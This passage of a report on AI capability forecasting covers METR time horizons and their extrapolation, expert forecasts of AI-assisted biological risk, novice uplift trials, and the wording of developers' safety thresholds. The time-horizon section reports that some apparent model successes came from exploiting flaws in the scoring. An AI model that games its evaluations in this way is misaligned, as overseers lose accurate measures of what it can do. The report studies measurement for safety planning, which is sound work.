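| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Surprisingly, release date did better than computing power in both two-step methods. Release date probably also reflects improvements in training methods, which the compute figure leaves out. The differences could be partly noise, because each group included few models that were the best of their time.

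The team then used release date and Elo to forecast scores for January 2026. For the best available tools and prompts, they predicted 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench, the hacking test. Compared with the actual results at the end of 2025, the forecasts were 6 points too high and 16 too low, a typical error of about 12 points, against 9.5 in the backtest. (The people surveyed by AI Digest missed in the same directions.)

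Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that better tools made little difference to Cybench scores at the time, probably because few people had tried to get high ones. This is a likely reason for the error in the Cybench forecast. They also warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models do more computation while answering, which was then a new way of improving them. A forecast that is 16 points too low is dangerous for a developer with a threshold on hacking, because a model could reach the threshold earlier than expected.

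### METR's time horizon

A percentage score stops being informative as it nears 100, and it is hard to say what 82 percent on Cybench means outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a task takes humans.

The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, experts estimate the time. Each model then attempts every task several times.

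An analysis by METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. If a task takes a human time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The fitted value *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h*(1/4)^(1/β). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent. The eightfold difference between these horizons corresponds to a β of two thirds.

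A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

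To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the record-setting models and fits a straight line. The result depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

Outside analysts have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But counting the humans who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling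 time. An error that affects only long tasks would change it, though, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks.

Even if a doubling time is correct, each doubling may not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

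### How far the measurements reach

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

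The problem is a shortage of long tasks. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. The best models succeeded at most of these long tasks. With so little data at the top, the curve's position depends heavily on results from shorter tasks. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change would make it a strictly better model. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and stretching it to the right. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours.

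Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

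### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose a developer wants to know when models will reach a 50 percent horizon of one month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, this takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.1 doublings. The true level could easily have been half or twice that, so the table also includes starting points of 20 and 80 hours. It shows the number of months from 20 November 2026:

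| Doubling time | From 20 hours | From 40 hours | From 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 3.6 months | 11.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 131 days | 13.2 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| 196 days | 19.7 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

The central estimate is early July 2027, with a range from February 2027 to July 2028. Uncertainty about today's level and uncertainty about the growth rate can each move the date by around seven months. The long-run trend in the original study had pointed to 2030.

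Models would reach month-long tasks later if the work has to be reliable. If the 80 percent horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, as Metavert found across recent models, it needs 2 to 3.3 more doublings than the 50 percent horizon to reach a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would get there between February and July 2028. Nobody can say much about 99 percent success, because METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

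All these dates depend on growth staying exponential. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates to infinity. But there is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually speed up, because an AI that could do everything humans can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has a setting for how strongly growth speeds up. METR points out that changing this setting alone moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

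Extrapolations like this can go wrong within two months, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January, she extended the trend from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, the forecast already felt much too conservative to her. A time horizon of one working week in November would be at the upper end of her January range.

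### Where the trend gives out

When a test saturates, forecasts based on it become harder to check as well as harder to make. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos before METR had measured it. It used a regression of time horizons on overall test performance, which explained 97.7 percent of the variation among 14 earlier models. A month later, METR announced that its measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, so nobody could tell whether the forecast was accurate.

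A new training method can change the trend. From 2024, developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers. The scaling law for text prediction doesn't cover this kind of training. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning raised the growth of time horizons from about threefold a year to about tenfold, and that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months means almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026.

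Forecasters who used data from before the bend predicted much slower progress than occurred. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters to developers who monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They roughly estimate that GPT-6 Astra’s horizon, in 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes, and that model had nearly saturated their test too.

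It is also unclear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80 percent horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam converted a general index of AI capability into his 26.7 hours, which is almost nine times the 3.1 hours METR had measured for Mythos in May. Real requests also include some that nobody could complete, and if those make up a fifth of the total, even a perfect model can't succeed on more than 80 percent. But 3.1 hours is still about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some difference is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can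 score them, which also makes them the kind of task that developers can train models on. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

Some abilities have no trend to extrapolate because there is no good test for them. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. A forecaster can extrapolate very little from a score of zero, and partial credit is much harder to define for a good research idea than for addition.

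Several frameworks set a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, which no test measures directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to rely on evaluators' judgment of Anthropic's internal evidence. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to start their own trend line.

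Biological weapons capability is even harder to extrapolate. Scores on biology questions follow a trend, but OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, and measuring that requires a new laboratory study with volunteers each time. Nobody has run enough comparable studies on successive models to calculate a doubling time.

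## Forecasting the harm a capability would cause

A developer that knew exactly when models would gain an ability would still have to estimate how much harm would follow. Forecasters approach this with conditional forecasts. They estimate the probability of some harm if models have the ability and if they lack it, then compare the two.

In practice, surveys often ask for the probability with the ability and for an overall probability, which already allows for the chance that the ability arrives. If *H* is the harm and *A* is the ability, then

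P(*H*) = P(*A*) × P(*H* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*H* given not *A*)

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.3 percent a year and the risk if AI has the ability at 1.5 percent. If they think the ability has a 10 percent chance of arriving, their estimates imply a risk of about 0.17 percent without it. They can't consistently give the ability more than a 20 percent chance, because 20 percent of 1.5 is already 0.3. If they later learn that the ability has arrived, they should raise their estimate to 1.5 percent, unless they have also learned something that lowers it.

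These two figures, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, are the median expert estimates from a study of biological risk, the subject with the most evidence.

### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then said, for each of thirteen capabilities, how their estimate would change if models had it by early 2026.

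One of the thirteen was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which include images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models matched the virologists. The generalists gave similar estimates.

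In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent, slightly lower than in the test-score scenario. One would expect a higher estimate here, because a test score is only weak evidence that models might help people in this way. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the panel could tell whether a capability would raise the risk or leave it much the same, but could not make much finer distinctions.

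The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards in the influenza scenario. They assumed that companies kept their models' weights private and made the models' refusals hard for users to get around, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent, which removes about nine tenths of the increase. A developer can't count on achieving that reduction alone, because the estimate assumes that governments act too.

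Most participants thought that models wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare existing models with the virologist teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. That was within about two months of the survey closing, and at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast. Models had probably also reached another of the thirteen abilities, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

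Based on the panel's figures, this news should have raised the risk estimate about fivefold. A later survey by the same institute, begun after o3's result, asked 77 people a nearly identical question, and the median was again 0.3 percent. The respondents may have been mostly different people from the panel, and some may have thought that new safeguards had offset the danger. Still, this is a reason not to read a conditional forecast as a prediction of what experts will think once the condition is met.

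A conditional forecast, like the prices in a conditional market, doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. Learning that models had matched top virologists by early 2026 would also suggest that they will be better at everything else by 2028, so part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may reflect those other abilities. This matters little if a developer uses the test only as a warning, which just has to come at the right time, but it matters more if the developer is deciding whether to remove virology knowledge from a model, because the other abilities would remain.

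### Building an estimate from parts

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk in stages. The estimate covers attacks in which at most five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of education by the share who could make a virus, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.

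Righetti then supposed that models enabled another 10 percent of the roughly 20 million people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The share with the skill would rise from 1 to 11 percent. Righetti also assumed that the share of them who would try would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Together, the two changes multiply the expected attempts from this group by 22. A laboratory study could check the figure for skill, but no experiment can test how many people would attempt mass murder.

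Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table compares these with the estimates from the earlier survey. The brackets show 90 percent ranges, which for the reviewers are the medians of their individual ranges.

| Source | Event | Baseline annual risk | With the abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
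| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by a very small group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | As above | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The risk rises five- to sevenfold in all three rows. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers were commenting on a report that contained Righetti's figures, and the two studies consider different abilities. The ranges are also so wide that the top of Righetti's baseline range is higher than the central estimate with AI help. Righetti notes that two researchers on nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, so people can agree on the stages and still disagree about the numbers that go into them.

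Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The report values the increase at about $100 billion and concludes that these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That conclusion depends on how one reads the definition, which describes the size of a harm. The 12,000 additional deaths are an average over a large chance that nothing happens and a small chance that millions die. A framework that sets thresholds by severity should specify whether they apply to the average harm per year or to the harm from a single event.

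### Novices in a laboratory

Both estimates assume that good advice from a model would make novices more capable. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this assumption between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

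A randomly chosen half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught anyone in either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent). This difference is far too small to suggest that models made people worse at the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

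The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Of the people with models, 69 percent grew the cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the full programme's five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62.

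### What forecasters expected from the trial

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results before they were available. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median forecasts for the share of people completing all three core tasks. The table also includes the rates that the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

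| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

The forecast for the group with models was clearly wrong. If the true rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet-only group could have missed by chance, since a true rate of 12 percent would produce five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time.

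It is less clear that forecasters overestimated how much models multiply a novice's chances. Their medians imply a factor of 2.3. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecasters' figure. On this measure the virologists did best, although their forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off. They thought the work was much easier for beginners than it was, but they didn't expect a chatbot to make a great difference. (The differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy, and with 17 virologists the ranking could be partly chance.)

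Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This modest revision is reasonable because the question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either.

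Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply. If 25 percent of participants succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median risk estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. This conditional forecast is more useful to a developer than one tied to a test score, because the condition is observable and closer to the harm.

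The forecasters may now expect too little. After seeing the results, their median prediction for the group with models was 7 percent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. That range is very narrow for models that nobody on the panel had seen tested in this way, and chance alone would move the result of a trial this size by more than the width of the range.

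### Large gains at a computer

Another group of researchers found that the same generation of models helped novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times, is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.)

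On the Virology Capabilities Test, where a correct answer means picking every true statement from a list, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them. Expert virologists scored 22.2 percent. The written tests had only ten participants, who each answered some questions with models and some without, but the gains were large and appeared in seven of the eight sets. In the remaining set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information.

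Laboratory work needs manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. This is a common explanation for the gap between this study and the trial, but it accounts only for the low success rates in the laboratory, not for the lack of a difference between the groups. Suppose a novice needs both correct instructions and manual skill, and that the two are independent. If models triple the chance of having correct instructions, they triple the chance of finishing, however rare manual skill is. A full explanation therefore has to show why models didn't give people in the laboratory a large advantage in knowing what to do.

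One reason is that the internet-only group had eight weeks to learn what to do. Its members could watch demonstrations, retry after a failure and see whether their cells were still alive. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A difficult exam question provides no such feedback, so someone without a model stays stuck.

Another reason is that the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which needs only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models requested the right materials and 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and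 only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41 percent instead of 21 percent. The people who chose correctly may have been more capable, though, so others might not have done as well with the same advice.

Such mistakes are hard for novices to notice. Experts write the questions in virology tests, and they know what to ask and which terms to use. A beginner in a laboratory has to describe a problem they don't understand and then judge whether the answer makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

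*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied planning, which requires more than answering questions but no laboratory work. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either a model or ordinary internet search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been used. Some of the model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological attacks. So a model can produce expert-level text without giving people a measurable advantage, at least by the researchers' standard.

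### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters expected the virology result at least five years later than it came, and they expected novices with models to succeed in the laboratory about five times as often as they did. A developer that believed both forecasts would have had no protections ready when a model reached the virology score, and would then have treated that score as stronger evidence of danger than it was. The two errors don't cancel out, because one is about timing and the other is about the size of an effect.

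In the institute's early 2025 survey, experts put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists on the test. In its later survey, experts put the risk at 1.3 percent if half of novices completed the laboratory tasks, a result about ten times better than the one Active Site found. This suggests that the experts in the earlier survey considered the test score at least as alarming as that laboratory result. The panels and questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

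There is decent evidence that forecasters generally expect AI models to reach a given test score later than they do, since panels have also underestimated scores in mathematics and programming. The evidence that forecasters overestimate practical usefulness is weaker. It comes mainly from a single trial of models from mid-2025, with nine successes in total. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or involved ten people or fewer.

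Other explanations fit the trial just as well. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science, so the error may have nothing to do with AI. The designers also misjudged how difficult the work would be for beginners, expecting growing cells to be harder than it was and the later tasks to be easier.

Outside biology, practical help doesn't always lag behind test scores. Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue, a crude measure of how useful customers find the models. A developer that assumed such a lag could be badly wrong about hacking, for example, where a model can do much of the work itself and doesn't need a novice to carry out physical steps.

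Even for biology, the gap may be narrowing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers think a new trial could find a larger benefit.

### What the median is worth

Estimates varied widely around the median of 0.3 percent. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Counting only the minimum of 100,000 deaths, those two risks imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A protection that costs tens of millions of dollars a year would be hard to justify for 5 expected deaths but easy for 1,000.

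The institute's charts for the July 2025 study show a 95 percent confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have changed with a different sample of experts, not how widely their opinions ranged. With enough experts, it would become very narrow even if half of them thought the danger negligible and the other half urgent.

Forecasters' estimates moved closer together in the second survey. The trial's results gave them good reason to converge, but they had also seen one another's estimates, which is a weaker reason. Accuracy on the trial doesn't show who was right about the risk. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median risk estimate of 0.18 percent before seeing the results and 0.10 percent afterwards, close to everyone else's estimates.

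Comparing two medians can also mislead. Suppose Leila puts the risk at 0.01 percent without a new ability and 1.5 percent with it. Omar says 0.3 percent in both cases, and Ruth says 1.5 percent in both. The median rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, as in the institute's study, although two of the three think the ability makes no difference and the third thinks it multiplies the risk by 150. To set a threshold, a developer needs to know how much each person's estimate changes and why, because Leila's reasons might be excellent or might rest on a misunderstanding that Omar could quickly clear up.

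Waiting to see which risk estimate is right isn't practical. Ninety years without such an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by only about a factor of three.

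## Writing a threshold under forecast uncertainty

Developers have to write thresholds before anyone knows whether the forecasts behind them are right. Careful wording can let people agree later on whether a model has crossed a threshold, although it can't remove the uncertainty in the forecasts. Forecasters likewise write resolution criteria so that people can agree on whether a predicted event happened.

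### Three definitions of help with a biological weapon

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help fairly unskilled people carry out a biological attack. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 High threshold with Anthropic's July 2026 wording and the April 2026 wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
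|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic technical background in the subject | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

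Two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the models of mid-2025 meet these definitions. One could cite the study in which novices with models scored more than three times as well on biology tests, and the other could cite the laboratory trial in which novices with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks. The definitions don't specify which study counts or how large a gain has to be. Google DeepMind's definition also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which nobody can learn by testing a model.

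A fixed point of comparison helps. If evaluators compared each model with the one before it, every model might add only a little help and none would ever cross the threshold. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what people with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise could achieve with full access to a model and with the online resources of 2023. Someone could design an experiment from that description, though Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Anthropic also kept a confidential list of the specific abilities that concerned it. There are good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't use the list to check the company's decision.

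People who write forecasting questions about company commitments face the same problem. AI Digest's 2025 survey avoided it by asking which risk ratings OpenAI would announce, but forecasters then had to predict the company's judgment as well as its models' abilities.

A question about the ability itself would need details that the frameworks leave out. One could ask whether, before 2028, a published trial with at least 150 novices will find that 25 percent complete a set of laboratory tasks with a model and fewer than 10 percent complete them without one. Nadia and Paul would agree on the answer. But a developer couldn't use this as its only threshold, because perhaps nobody will run the trial.

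A clearly worded threshold can still pick out the wrong models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which leaves little room for argument. But in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice warned that this figure might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. Their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

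### When AI research counts as automated

A threshold for automated AI research has to specify how much of the work models do, or how much faster progress has become. Anthropic has changed its answer several times:

| Version | Test |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | At the lower threshold, a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. At the higher one, a single year brings as much progress as two average years from 2018 to 2024. |
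| February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The phrase about two years means twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation |

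The entry-level researcher is a hard standard to apply because a model's strengths differ from a new employee's. A model might write code faster than any junior researcher and still fail to notice that an experiment is pointless, and people can disagree about whether that counts as fully automating the job. For a while, Anthropic could rely on a simpler checkpoint. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, it couldn't be near the threshold. The checkpoint stopped being useful as models improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out the entry-level threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

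The 2025 version of the two-years-in-one test came with a calculation based on effective compute, a measure that treats better methods as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years of such growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and if the true factor was 2, two years of growth would be only about 550-fold. Whether a year of 800-fold growth crosses the threshold therefore depends on which factor is right.

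The February 2026 wording had a different problem, which was that it could refer to either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's productivity, but experiments still have to wait for chips, so progress speeds up by only 30 percent. Readers would have disagreed about whether this met the threshold. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic explained in April that it meant the rate of progress.

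Anthropic still had to decide what to compare the rate with. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI tools keep it steady, then AI has doubled the rate of progress even though the observed rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided in July that this case doesn't count, because steady progress may continue without accelerating. Under the current rule, the rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

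People can still disagree about how to measure progress. By METR's measure of time horizons, the rate of progress had already more than doubled before Anthropic wrote the February version. Someone could argue that a new training method caused this rather than automated research, and that the baseline should therefore include the faster rate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine a test of what models can do with a test of how fast the field is moving:

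| | What models can do | How fast AI progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers, with costs within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Act as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at a comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates, through use of the model |

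Google DeepMind treats these as two separate levels. The wording of its automation level is ambiguous, because a model that can do the work of "any team" might be able to replace every team or only one.

Tests based on the speed of AI progress give little warning. If "several months" means three, AI will have made as much progress as it would in fifteen months at the 2024 rate before OpenAI can confirm that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and the superhuman researcher a leading one. Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of progress that it expects as well as one that it observes. This could give earlier warning, but it makes a forecast part of the threshold, so people can disagree about future progress as well as current progress.

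### Where to put the trigger

For an ability that grows exponentially, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the safety margin between the trigger and the dangerous level is easiest to calculate in doublings.

Suppose a developer tests its models every *I* months, needs *L* months to build and check protections, and expects the ability to double every *d* months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger, and the developer doesn't discover that models have passed it until the next test, *I* months later. Protections then take another *L* months. By then, the ability has doubled (*I* + *L*)/*d* times.

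The tests may also understate what the model can do. If *D* is the dangerous task length, and the model can really do tasks *s* times as long as the tests suggest, the trigger *T* must satisfy

*T* ≤ *D* / (*s* × 2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*))

As an invented example, suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can do 64-hour tasks, that the developer tests every two months, and that protections take six. The margin has to cover eight months of growth:

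| Doubling time | Doublings in eight months | Trigger if tests are accurate | Trigger if tests understate ability twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 2.5 months | 3.2 | 7 hours | 3.5 hours |

Suppose the developer sets the trigger at 16 hours, expecting a doubling time of four months, but the actual time is 2.5 months. Models then reach the dangerous level after five months, so in the worst case the protections arrive three months late. By then, models can do tasks that take people 147 hours. If the tests also understate ability by half, the protections are five and a half months late.

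The developer can reduce the margin it needs by preparing faster, although it can't choose how fast models improve. If it cuts the time needed for protections from six months to three, the margin has to cover only five months. With a doubling time of 2.5 months, the trigger can go back up to 16 hours. Building some of the protections in advance has the same effect.

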